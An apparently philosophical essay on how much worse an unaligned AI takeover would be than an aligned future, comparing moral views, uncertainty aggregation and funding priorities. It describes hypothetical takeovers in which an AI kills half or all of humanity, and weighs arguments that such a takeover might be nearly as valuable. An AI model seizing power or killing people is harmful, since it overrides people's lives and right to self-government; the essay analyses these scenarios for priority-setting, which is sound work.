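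People disagree about human futures partly because they use "aligned" in different ways. It can describe an AI that does the tasks people give it, one that promotes what those people care about, or one that promotes what they would care about after ideal reflection. Soares means the third when he expects so much from an aligned superintelligence, and his expectation is close to true by definition if the values people would reach are good. But customers mostly pay for the first kind. For example, a company that buys an AI to run its warehouses doesn't want it to conclude that the company should give its profits away.

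An aligned AI could still make good outcomes more likely, because people could ask it to challenge their values or to negotiate fair deals with their rivals. Christiano's preference for keeping the choice open depends on people doing this. If they use it only to get more of what they already want, whatever moral mistakes they were making when they gained control may persist.

### If good arguments would persuade an AI too

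The opening table holds the value of the AI's future at 1% while varying the value of the human future. That may be a mistake, because some reasons for optimism about people also apply to AIs.

A common view is that people would come to agree after enough reflection, while AIs and aliens would reach different views. Greenblatt holds a version of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than either general convergence or almost no convergence. If the target is very narrow, sharing a human brain and upbringing isn't enough to lead billions of people to it. They would need something else, such as arguments for the correct view that are much stronger than those for other views, or a quality in good experiences that lets anyone who has them recognize that they are good. Either could lead other kinds of mind to the same view.

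This can change r a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that morality has this kind of pull. If it does, people achieve 90% of the best feasible value, and otherwise they achieve 1%. Their average is then 9.9%, almost all of it from the cases where the pull exists. If an unaligned AI would achieve 45% in those cases and nothing in the others, its average is 4.5% and r is about 0.45. If the AI would understand the arguments but not care, r is 0.

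Even an AI that knows what is right might well not care. But plenty of people who think they should give more to charity don't, and a human future worth 90% would require most of them, or at least those with the most power, to start acting on their beliefs.

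## How the ranking changes with the moral view

Two people can agree about everything an AI would do after taking over and still disagree about how bad the takeover would be. To compare moral views, suppose the facts are these:

- **Extinction:** a pandemic kills everyone and nobody ever settles space.
- **Aligned future:** everyone now alive gets a very long and happy life, and their descendants settle the galaxies.
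- **Takeover:** the AI kills half of all people and lets the other half live just as long and happily on Earth. It fills the galaxies with as many conscious AIs as there would have been human descendants, each a tenth as well off.

### Counting every future life

For a total utilitarian, r is about 0.1 here, and the deaths of half of humanity barely affect it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They also consider a far lower figure, 10^14, that excludes digital minds and space settlement. Even with that figure, the eight billion people alive today are less than 0.01% of the total, and reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives.

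Total utilitarians may not rank the outcomes in this order. They would rank the takeover first if the AIs were happier than our descendants would have been, and last if the AIs were miserable.

### Counting only people alive today

Barnett's essay on unaligned AI also considers two perspectives that aren't utilitarian in this sense. One, which he calls near-termist, gives priority to people who are alive now or will be within the next 100 years or so. On this view, AI that killed everyone would be bad mainly because of those deaths. Barnett adds that this wouldn't be far worse than what we already face, since ageing will kill billions of people over the next several decades.

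Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on a similar view. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%. (Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.)

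In the example, half of all people get 1,400 years and the rest get none, for an average of 700, so r is 0.5. If the AI gave the survivors no new medicine, the average would be 20 years and r would be about 0.01. So the AI's treatment of the survivors can matter more than the number of people it kills.

The same arithmetic makes the first version of the takeover, at 700 years, look much better than a world without superintelligence, at 40. Bostrom notes that because misaligned AI might not kill everyone, the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be 100%. One critic replied with a deal that kills 97% of people at once and gives each survivor 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, yet most people would find the deal appalling. Someone can care only about people alive today without thinking that extra centuries for a few make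 up for killing the rest.

The value of r also depends on how much people gain from extra resources. Greenblatt pointed out that someone who wanted as much happiness as possible for people alive today should want to fill the galaxies with happy copies of them. On that view, r would be close to 0 if an AI left people only the Earth. But he thinks people who say they care about those alive today usually mean that each further gain matters less. In that case, survivors could get nearly everything that matters from a tiny share of the universe, and r would depend mostly on how many people survived.

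### If adding happy lives is neutral

Many people think we should make people happy but have no reason to create additional happy people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper notes that extinction would not be such a great loss on this view, because people who never exist would miss nothing.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that preventing a bad AI takeover needn't lose its importance in the same way. Unlike extinction, a takeover would still leave a civilisation, but a different one. Greaves and MacAskill give a reason to expect the AI's civilisation to be large: more resources and workers would help the AI whatever it wants. Those workers may also matter morally. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate on existential risk cited MacAskill's book for the claim that much work on AI risk both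 improves the future and makes extinction less likely.

This argument works only if the AI civilisation contains someone whose life can go well or badly. If the AIs feel nothing and have no interests, a lethal takeover leaves nobody behind, just as extinction does. Someone who is neutral about adding happy lives then has no long-term reason to mind the takeover. So the argument doesn't apply to the unconscious paperclip maximiser, the usual example of a takeover that wastes the future.

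Another problem arises if the AIs do have lives of their own. The AIs in the example are a tenth as well off as our descendants would have been, but none of them would have existed in the aligned future, and our descendants will never exist if the AIs take over. So the takeover harms people now alive but makes no future individual worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

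What follows depends on the kind of person-affecting view:

- **Narrow views.** An outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular individual. The takeover is then bad only for people who would exist either way, who are mostly people now alive, and MacAskill's argument fails.
- **Wide views.** If someone will exist either way, it is better for them to be someone with a better life. The takeover is then a huge loss, even though no particular future individual suffers it, and the argument works.

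However, wide views make r hard to define. Suppose that adding either our happy descendants or the less happy AIs to an empty universe makes it neither better nor worse. If "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good", then V(A) = V(E) = V(U), where V counts only the long-term future. This contradicts the claim that the aligned future is better than the takeover. To avoid the contradiction, someone with a wide view has to say that extinction isn't comparable in value with either future. They can still rank the aligned future above the takeover, but they can't say where the takeover falls on a scale from extinction to the aligned future.

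Greenblatt rejects purely person-affecting views because they imply indifference to the torture of any number of new people. But most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. Under this *asymmetry*, a takeover that filled space with suffering AIs would be terrible, because existing would be bad for each of them regardless of who else might have existed instead. MacAskill's argument is therefore strong if the AI civilisation is full of misery, but it requires a wide view if the civilisation is merely disappointing.

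Even someone who agrees that the AI's civilisation would be worse may doubt that we have a duty to prevent it for the sake of the far future. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that when the stakes are high enough, we ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen rejects this principle in *Staking Our Future*, arguing that the non-identity problem gives us plausible grounds to deny that we ought to improve the far future just because doing so would be best.

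Forethought's MacAskill notes that anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long term is judging one civilisation to be worse than another. He sees no strong reason to trust such a judgment about people and AI but refuse to make one about whether the United States or China should dominate the world. So a wide view that makes AI takeover important may also make many political choices important.

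### Attachment to the species or its culture

Barnett's other perspective, which he calls human species preservationism, values the survival of humanity over and above the lives and wishes of the people now alive. A species preservationist might accept a 100-year delay to a cure for ageing, and the deaths of billions of people it could have saved, if the delay reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cared mainly about present people would probably refuse. According to Barnett, the two perspectives differ in practice mainly over delaying AI.

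If survival is all that matters, the takeover in the example is as good as the aligned future, because the species survives in both. A takeover that killed everyone would be as bad as the pandemic, however happy the AIs were. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, which would make the average r about 0.75.

Few people want only for humans to survive, since a few thousand humans in an AI's zoo would be enough for that. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler names other things we would lose with the human race, including beautiful singing, hilarious jokes, warm family celebrations and intimate friendship. He thinks valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. For someone who cares about human culture in this way, a takeover is bad if the survivors stop making anything of their own and only consume entertainment that AIs produce.

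Such a person might also prefer a lethal takeover to extinction if the AIs kept playing our music and writing in our languages. That depends on whether a tradition can continue without the people who began it or the AIs would only be imitating it.

People who agree that we should prevent human extinction may want to preserve different things. Some longtermist philosophers use "human" to include any descendants who matter morally at least as much as we do, even digital ones. They could think it good for such beings to replace *Homo sapiens*, while someone attached to the biological species would regard that replacement as the extinction we should prevent.

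### Putting suffering first

Someone who gives overriding priority to preventing suffering will probably rank extinction first, provided nobody else fills the universe with suffering in our place. Tomasik's rough totals for suffering under human and AI control were nearly equal. *Thoughts on AI pause*, an essay on Magnus Vinding's website, likewise finds it about equally urgent to avoid horrific human-controlled futures and horrific AI-controlled ones.

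This ranking doesn't imply that anyone should cause extinction. A person can think an empty universe would be better and still think it wrong to kill people to produce one. They also have good practical reasons to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive, because they will need those people's help to prevent future cruelty.

The table gives each view's usual ranking for the example. Narrow person-affecting views give nearly the same results as the second row.

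| Moral view | Order, best first | r in the example | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every future life counts | Aligned, takeover, extinction | 0.1 | How happy the AIs are |
| Only people now alive count | Aligned, takeover, extinction | 0.5 | How the AI treats people |
| Adding happy lives is neutral (wide view) | Aligned above takeover, with extinction not comparable in the long term | None | Whether the AIs can feel |
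| The species should survive | Aligned and takeover tie, then extinction | 1 | Whether any humans survive |
| Human culture should continue | Aligned, takeover, extinction | Between 0 and 1 | Whether people still have a culture of their own |
| Preventing suffering comes first | Extinction, then the other two in an uncertain order | Not meaningful | Which civilisation causes more suffering |

The aligned future ranks first or joint first in every row except the last. The views differ much more on how much worse the takeover is than the aligned future, so r depends heavily on which view is chosen.

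### Three views of extinction by superintelligence

A classification from bioethics sorts views about extinction by how they judge the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about whether anything would be bad, or good, about humanity no longer existing.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the process that causes it. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, and some people who hold these views think it is by far the greatest one. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of the last 1% would end humanity's future. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better if humanity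 no longer existed, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy so much of nature.

Suppose a superintelligence used honest arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later. On an equivalence view, this need not be bad. A further-loss theorist would think it a tragedy, and the 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A pro-extinctionist would think it a good outcome.

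If the superintelligence killed everyone instead, people with any of the three views would be horrified. Equivalence theorists can hold that this would be worse than any other catastrophe, since it would kill the most people. Victims who knew the world was ending might also feel a despair that an ordinary disaster doesn't cause. Most pro-extinctionists reject killing, and the philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if it comes from people choosing not to have children. But pro-extinctionists think the world would be better once everyone was dead.

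This classification assumes that the superintelligence has no moral value of its own. If it builds a civilisation whose members matter morally, the ranking changes more under some of the three views than under others.

An equivalence theorist would still judge the end of humanity by the deaths and suffering involved, and would have to judge the AI's civilisation separately. A further-loss theorist's judgment would depend a lot on which loss they had in mind. Conscious AIs could replace the lost happiness, and even unconscious ones might finish the scientific work we had begun, but neither could replace human families. Many pro-extinctionists would have to reconsider whether the world had improved. A pessimist who wanted suffering to end might see it spread to other galaxies, and an environmentalist who wanted people gone for nature's sake might see factories cover the Earth. For them, a takeover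 could be worse than extinction by pandemic, even if both killed people equally painfully.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer human successors?

Barnett thinks that valuing the human species for its own sake is speciesist, because it rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable. If a human and an AI have equally rich lives, having human ancestors doesn't make the human's happiness matter more. People have often thought that others mattered less because they belonged to a different group, and we now regard many of those judgments as prejudice.

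Barnett also doubts that "human" describes what people care about most. He said he might identify more with a language model trained to behave as he does than with the human species.

But people can prefer human control without thinking that human lives matter more. Greenblatt said he would expect aliens who took over the universe to achieve 50% to 90% of the value of human control, and AIs to achieve 10% to 30%. He would also be fairly happy to hand the universe to dogs that people had made as intelligent as humans, if they did so in a reasonable way. He trusted AIs less because he expected those that seized power to use it worse, but he said that learning more about them could change his mind. Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs that learn from human data, and suspected a bias towards creatures that evolved. Greenblatt may be wrong about what AIs would do, but that wouldn't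 mean he thinks their lives matter less.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar charge on their book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, but only after it understands far more about how to do so safely.

A stronger defence of partiality is that people can reasonably prefer a human civilisation even if the AI's would be just as good. Parents can put their own children first without believing that other children matter less, and they can accept that other parents will do the same. If Scheffler is right that valuing something involves wanting it to last, people who love human life have a reason to want it to continue that doesn't apply to an equally good AI civilisation. They could act on this reason while agreeing that AIs deserve rights and protection from cruelty.

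But partiality usually has limits. You may buy your child a bicycle rather than give the money to a stranger's child who needs it more, but you may not let a thousand strangers die to get the bicycle. Suppose someone counts a human successor's well-being k times as much as an AI's, and the two civilisations would otherwise be equally good. Then r = 1/k. If k is 2, r is 0.5, and the weighting could be a reasonable preference for one's own kind. If k is a million, r is one in a million, and the weighting seems little different in practice from thinking that AIs don't matter.

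Partiality also normally depends on a relationship, and we have little relationship with people who might live in another galaxy a billion years from now. They might be digital, share none of our customs and find us as strange as we would find an AI. If a shared culture connects us to them, AIs trained on human writing may have some of that connection too. So partiality gives us a strong reason to protect people now alive and their communities, but a much weaker reason to insist that our descendants should own distant galaxies.

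People can also object to a takeover without favouring humans, because they have a right to govern themselves. People who resist annexation needn't believe that they matter more than the invaders, or even that they would govern better. The right to self-government is a reason to resist an AI that seizes power even if its civilisation would be as good as ours, though it doesn't apply if people freely choose to hand over control.

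## Whether a fraction of the good future is a sensible measure

Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked readers for the best case that AI could cause a catastrophe, then argued with Greenblatt in the comments for several days. Barnett suspected that Greenblatt thought losing control to AI was far worse than everyone now alive dying, while Greenblatt thought Barnett saw little to lose. By the time they gave the numbers mentioned earlier, 10% to 30% from Greenblatt and 15% from Barnett, Greenblatt had already begun to wonder whether they had only "minor quantitative disagreements".

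The value ratio, r, is useful because it shows how much people disagree. Two people who both call a takeover "very bad" may give values of r that differ by a factor of a thousand, and people who seem to be opponents may give nearly the same value.

People can also use r directly in decisions, and a range for r is enough if every value in it favors the same option. Suppose a charity can move 2 percentage points of probability from extinction to an aligned future, or 3 points from takeover to an aligned future. The first option gains 2% of the aligned future's value and the second gains 3% × (1 − r), so working on takeover is better if r is below one third. All the figures Greenblatt and Barnett gave are below that, so they could both choose to work on takeover without settling whether r is 0.1 or 0.3.

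### A percentage of what?

When Greenblatt asked how much value a takeover would lose, Barnett replied that the key question was "compared to what?" He scored aligned AI at 100% if built the next day and 50% if built in 100 years, and unaligned AI at 15% and 25% for the same dates. By these scores, unaligned AI built in 100 years is worth a quarter of aligned AI built the next day, but half of aligned AI built at the same time. The score for aligned AI falls with delay because Barnett cares about people now alive and their communities, many of which will be gone in 100 years. Quoting his 25% as an estimate of r would mix the value lost by waiting with the value lost to misalignment.

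Writers may measure against different baselines, so one could say 3% and another 30% and mean the same thing. Greenblatt's 10% to 30% is relative to a future under human control. If people would reach 10% of the value of the best feasible future, his range becomes 1% to 3% of that value, and if they would reach half, it becomes 5% to 15%.

The best feasible future also depends on how likely you think very good outcomes are. Moorhouse and MacAskill define it as the 99.99th percentile, but in their example of five scores multiplied together they use the 99.9th, which is about 0.48. With the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64, the same average future is worth 4.9% of the best feasible future instead of 6.5%.

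The best reply is that r avoids this problem. Moving the top of the scale changes the scores of the human future and the AI future by the same factor, which cancels when you divide one score by the other. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* likewise compares unaligned AI with its likely alternatives rather than with an ideal.

But r becomes unstable when the human future is barely better than extinction. If the human future scores 2 out of 100 and the AI future scores 1, r is 0.5, and lowering the human score by one point doubles r to 1. If the human future scores 50, the same change hardly affects r. When the human score is low, it is better to give both scores, so readers can see that the whole dispute is about one or two points.

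### Does twice as much space make a future twice as good?

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose an AI leaves people some of them and does nothing of value with the rest, and people use their share as well as they would have used them all. The table shows r both if value rises in proportion to resources and if it levels off, so that n galaxies are worth n/(n + 1) and no future can be worth more than 1.

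| Galaxies left to people | r if value is proportional | r if value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000000005 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.00000000045 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.000000005 | 0.99 |
| 10 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Because gambles define the scale, anyone who accepts the middle column must prefer a one-in-ten-billion chance of an aligned future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty that people will keep the whole Milky Way. Many people would call that preference fanatical, and Moorhouse and MacAskill treat choices like this as a reason to consider views on which value has an upper limit.

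They call a view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and *easygoing* if many do. Proportional views are fussy for two reasons. They require a great future to use nearly all the galaxies, and to use them in nearly the best way. The best uses are probably much better than typical ones. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense.

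A view that sets an upper limit on value isn't necessarily easygoing. The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Human decisions would then affect only a tiny stretch of the value curve, which is almost straight over that stretch. By the formula in the table, two galaxies in an otherwise empty universe are worth 1.33 times as much as one. If a million flourishing galaxies already exist elsewhere, adding two is worth 1.999998 times as much as adding one, so the value added is almost exactly proportional to the number of galaxies added.

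The limit could apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. The ranking of futures can then depend on whether good and bad things go through the formula separately or together. Suppose one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. If you apply the formula to good and bad separately, the first future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the second is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, so the second is better. If you subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first future has 9 units and is worth 0.90, so the first is better.

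Treating good and bad separately makes a view extremely fussy about suffering. An aligned civilisation that filled 20 billion galaxies with good lives but had one galaxy's worth of suffering would score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An AI that left people one galaxy and caused no suffering anywhere would also score 0.5, so r would be 1.

Only the version that subtracts bad from good first is clearly easygoing, and it has strange results too. If a million galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of bad, adding one small utopia around a single star could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They make a strong case that easygoing views are hard to state without absurd results, but their case for fussy views is weaker because the proportional view has absurd results too.

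Many people probably hold something like an easygoing view. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a person who needs only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. He thinks this position is harder to defend than it looks, though not "totally doomed". For this person, r could be close to 1 after a bloodless takeover by an AI that built nothing but paperclips. r is still useful because each view gives a definite answer, but readers can learn little from an estimate of r until they know how its author values extra galaxies.

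### What an average can hide

Two people can both put r at 0.1 and expect very different futures. One might think that any takeover would be about a tenth as good as an aligned future. The other might give a takeover a 20% chance of being just as good as an aligned future, a 79% chance of being worthless, and a 1% chance of being ten times as bad as an aligned future is good. The second view also averages out to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

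The second person has options that the first doesn't. If developers could make the terrible cases merely worthless, r would double to 0.2, even if no AI became more obedient. Knowing r is enough for choosing between preventing extinction and preventing takeover, but someone who can influence which kind of AI takes over needs to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Averaging the ratios from different scenarios can also give the wrong value for r. In the earlier example where people achieve little without conscious AI, a 10% chance that AIs can feel gave an r of about 0.92. The ratio is 1 if they can feel and 0 if they can't, so weighting these ratios by their probabilities would wrongly give 0.1.

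The difference can change decisions. The unaligned future has an expected value of 0.1 and the aligned future 0.109, so a coin flip between the aligned future and extinction has an expected value of about 0.055. The takeover for certain is therefore better than the coin flip. Someone who believed that r was 0.1 would choose the coin flip anyway, because they would think the unaligned future was only a tenth as good as the aligned one. Averaging the ratios leads to this mistake because it gives a full 90% weight to the case where AIs can't feel, although almost nothing is at stake in that case.

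Health economists have the same problem when they divide a treatment's cost by its effect. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) showed that dividing the average cost by the average effect follows from the foundations of the field. Averaging the ratios instead is inconsistent and can lead to wasteful choices.

The mistake can also exaggerate the strength of a good argument. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) compares ensuring that humanity survives with perfecting its future if it does, and counts an AI takeover as a failure to survive. If survival is 80% likely and the future would then be worth 10% of the best feasible, ensuring survival gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and perfecting the future gains 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is 36 times as much. The ratio rises to 361 if the two figures are 95% and 5%, and to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%.

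The expected ratio is the wrong number for setting priorities, though MacAskill is right to add that it may be higher than your median estimate if you take the extreme cases seriously. If the three cases are equally likely, the average of the ratios is about 3,400. But the average gain is about 86.8 points from perfecting the future and 0.75 from ensuring survival, so perfecting the future offers about 115 times as much on these numbers. That is still far more, but it is lower than the median ratio of 361.

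### When theories share no unit

Averaging the values before dividing works only if a unit of value means the same thing in every case. It does if you are unsure only about facts, such as whether AIs can feel, because you can measure every case by the same moral view. But if you are unsure which moral view is right, there may be no common unit.

Some moral theories don't define the fraction r, even on their own terms. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) sort theories by the comparisons they allow. An *interval-scale* theory gives the relative sizes of differences in value, as Celsius does for temperature, where zero is arbitrary but one gap can be twice another. This is all that r requires, because r is one difference divided by another, so doubling every value or adding 10 to all of them leaves it unchanged.

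An *ordinal* theory only ranks outcomes. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for extinction, takeover and an aligned future give the same ranking as 0, 1 and 100, but r is 0.5 with the first set and 0.01 with the second. Neither value of r is meaningful, so someone with such a theory should give only a ranking. Other theories can't even rank every pair of outcomes. On the wide person-affecting view, for example, extinction is not comparable with the other two futures.

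Combining several theories is difficult even when r is a sensible measure for each one. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their confidence equally between three utilitarian views.

| Outcome | No limit on value | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
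| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Suppose an AI takes over, leaves people a common-sense utopia in the solar system and does nothing of value elsewhere. Suppose also that the aligned future would have been the best feasible one. Then r is 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two, and the average across the three views is about 0.53.

That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. We could instead match the first and third views on how bad suffering is, since neither limits how bad it can be. The worst feasible future must then score the same on both, so we multiply the first column by 10,000. The second and third views still agree about good outcomes, so their columns stay the same. The takeover's three scores now add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and the aligned future's to 10,002, so r is about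 0.0003. This is about 2,000 times smaller than before, although the person's confidence in each view and each view's own r have not changed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a good reason to reject the first method. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than previously thought. Anyone using the first method would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former influence on choices of a known size, just because the universe turned out to be bigger. This doesn't show that the second method is right, and they don't draw a strong conclusion.

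The choice of method can also reverse a decision. The paper compares a safe option with a risky one. The safe option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The first method strongly favours the safe option, while the second strongly favours the risky one. A third method, which gives every view the same typical spread of values, slightly favours the safe option.

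Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory you find at all credible. One such method ranks the options under each theory and gives them points by position, as in some elections.

The answer is more hopeful when the doubt is about whose feelings count. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* discusses a puzzle from Holden Karnofsky. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a person's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. With a person as the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. With a chicken as the unit, a person is worth 100 chickens in one case and infinitely many in the other, so helping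 people is always better.

The essay's solution is to use human experience as the unit, for AIs as well as animals. We know directly how bad our own pain is, but we are uncertain how much of the same thing other minds have. This is a sensible way to include doubts about AI consciousness in r, and it turns them into questions of fact.

It doesn't settle disagreements about what makes a human life go well. If satisfying a preference is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as avoiding a pain, then on average it matters 1.25 times as much as avoiding the pain, but avoiding the pain also matters 1.25 times as much as satisfying the preference. The essay accepts this and proposes a separate calculation for each starting point. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* reports Tomasik's more pessimistic view that values from different moral theories have no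 common unit. If he is right, a person torn between theories can give r for each theory and their confidence in that theory, but not an overall r.

### What the fraction leaves out

A violent coup and a free handover could lead to the same civilisation. If V counts only how many lives there are and how well they go, the two differ in value only by the deaths and suffering along the way. Greenblatt's definition of takeover, in the notes for Redwood Research, depends partly on how the AIs get their power. Most people would see taking control by force as wrong in itself, but r gives that wrong no weight if V is defined this way. MacAskill also sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process.

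Even if V included these wrongs, they would count for almost nothing on a scale built for the whole future. Suppose each of eight billion murders counted as heavily as the loss of a million good lives. The total would be 8 × 10^15 lives, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^24 that Greaves and MacAskill consider a reasonable minimum. Someone who thinks such a wrong matters no less because the future is large should leave it out of r. They can treat it as a limit on what anyone may do, and use r only to compare the options that remain.

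Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this by separating what is valuable from what is right to choose. A person can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to impose that risk on everyone else. MacAskill also suspects that even people who reject this kind of reasoning need something like a scale of outcomes, because without one they would struggle to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

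A low score can also make a future sound barren, as Moorhouse warns. On the unlimited view in the table, even the common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001. The score measures how far a future after a takeover would fall short of what was possible. You would need a description of the survivors' lives to know whether they would be glad to be alive.

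## What the ratio implies for alignment and other priorities

A funder choosing between AI alignment and pandemic prevention needs to know how likely each outcome is and how good an aligned future would be, as well as the value ratio. A model with three outcomes combines these numbers. Extinction is worth 0, an aligned future is worth a, and an unaligned future is worth ra, where r is the value ratio and the best feasible future is worth 1. Moving one percentage point of probability to an aligned future gains 0.01a if the point comes from extinction, and 0.01a(1 − r) if it comes from an unaligned future.

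Suppose an aligned future is 75% likely, takeover 20% and extinction 5%, and that a and r are both 0.1. A takeover is then worth a × r = 0.01, and the expected value of the future is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.077. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to alignment adds 0.0009, and moving one from extinction to alignment adds 0.001.

Preventing a pandemic usually doesn't determine which future follows, because the survivors still have to deal with AI. If the relative odds of the other two outcomes stay the same, about 79% of the probability removed from extinction goes to an aligned future and 21% to takeover. Reducing extinction risk by a point is then worth about 0.0008, slightly less than reducing takeover risk by a point.

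Making the takeover go better can also be worth a lot. Raising its value from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to expected value, as much as moving about 2.2 percentage points of probability from takeover to alignment. Raising the value of the aligned future from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.0075, as much as moving about 8.3 points. This gain is larger because the aligned future is nearly four times as likely as the takeover.

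The table shows how the comparison changes with r. The middle columns give gains as a percentage of the aligned future's value.

| r | Move one point from takeover to alignment | Prevent one point of extinction | Points of takeover prevented that equal a rise of 0.1 in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.50% | 0.68% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.79% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90% | 0.81% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.89% | 4.0 |
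| 0.9 | 0.10% | 0.98% | 20 |
| 1.5 | −0.50% | 1.11% | None, since preventing takeover does harm |

Point for point, preventing takeover is better when r is below about 0.17. But a point of extinction risk may be much harder to remove, because there are only five of them to begin with. If the same money would remove a tenth of either risk, it would prevent 2 points of takeover or half a point of extinction, and takeover would be the better target until r reached about 0.76. So the conclusion depends at least as much on what money can achieve as on r. (If other civilisations would replace us, preventing extinction is worth less, and r is lower too.)

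### Survival times flourishing

Forethought's case for improving the future, by MacAskill and Trammell, uses a simpler model with two factors. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that no event this century locks in a future worth almost nothing. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive in that sense. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

If S is 80% and F is 10%, adding a percentage point to F does 8 times as much good as adding one to S. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each factor's shortfall from 100%, which gives F the same 36-fold advantage as the earlier comparison of perfecting the future with ensuring survival.

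This figure measures the size of the two problems, not how easy either is to solve. MacAskill and Trammell think flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. Most people don't want to die, and by the US government's usual figure of about $10 million per life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies used well. When MacAskill repeated the calculation in the *Existential Choices Symposium*, an online discussion, one reader doubted that the figure officials use for small safety improvements is a good guide to what people would pay to prevent the end of the world. Even without a precise figure, though, people would pay far more to survive than to have distant galaxies used well.

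MacAskill and Trammell also think flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and say this is where their case is most likely to fail. A company can fund alignment research on its own, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of space would need wide agreement. Some of these questions will come up only when AI can do most of the work on them, which makes early effort less useful. A new field may also take too long to build if superintelligence arrives within about three years. But MacAskill and Trammell were once very sceptical that anyone could usefully work on AI takeover, and dozens of organisations now do.

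They think the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival, and that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these estimates would make flourishing a much higher priority than survival. They conclude only that it is in at least "the same ballpark", which is reasonable because tractability is so uncertain.

Their example of which worlds get saved could matter more for alignment than for their own comparison. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The average flourishing is 10% and the average risk is 20%. If you prevent a catastrophe, the chance that you live in the badly run world is 38 / (38 + 2) = 95%. The future you saved is therefore worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10%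 average across both worlds.

The correction is larger if the catastrophe is a takeover worth 1%. Preventing it then gains 1.9 − 1 = 0.9 points of value instead of 10 − 1 = 9, a tenfold reduction, and r rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. A badly run world might also produce a worse AI, which would partly offset this reduction. MacAskill and Trammell mention another reason for doubt. If much better algorithms are possible, AI could become dangerous sooner, but each computer could also produce more value in a good future, so the riskiest worlds might also be those where a good future is worth the most. They find this argument weaker but consider the matter debatable.

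### When a takeover counts as survival

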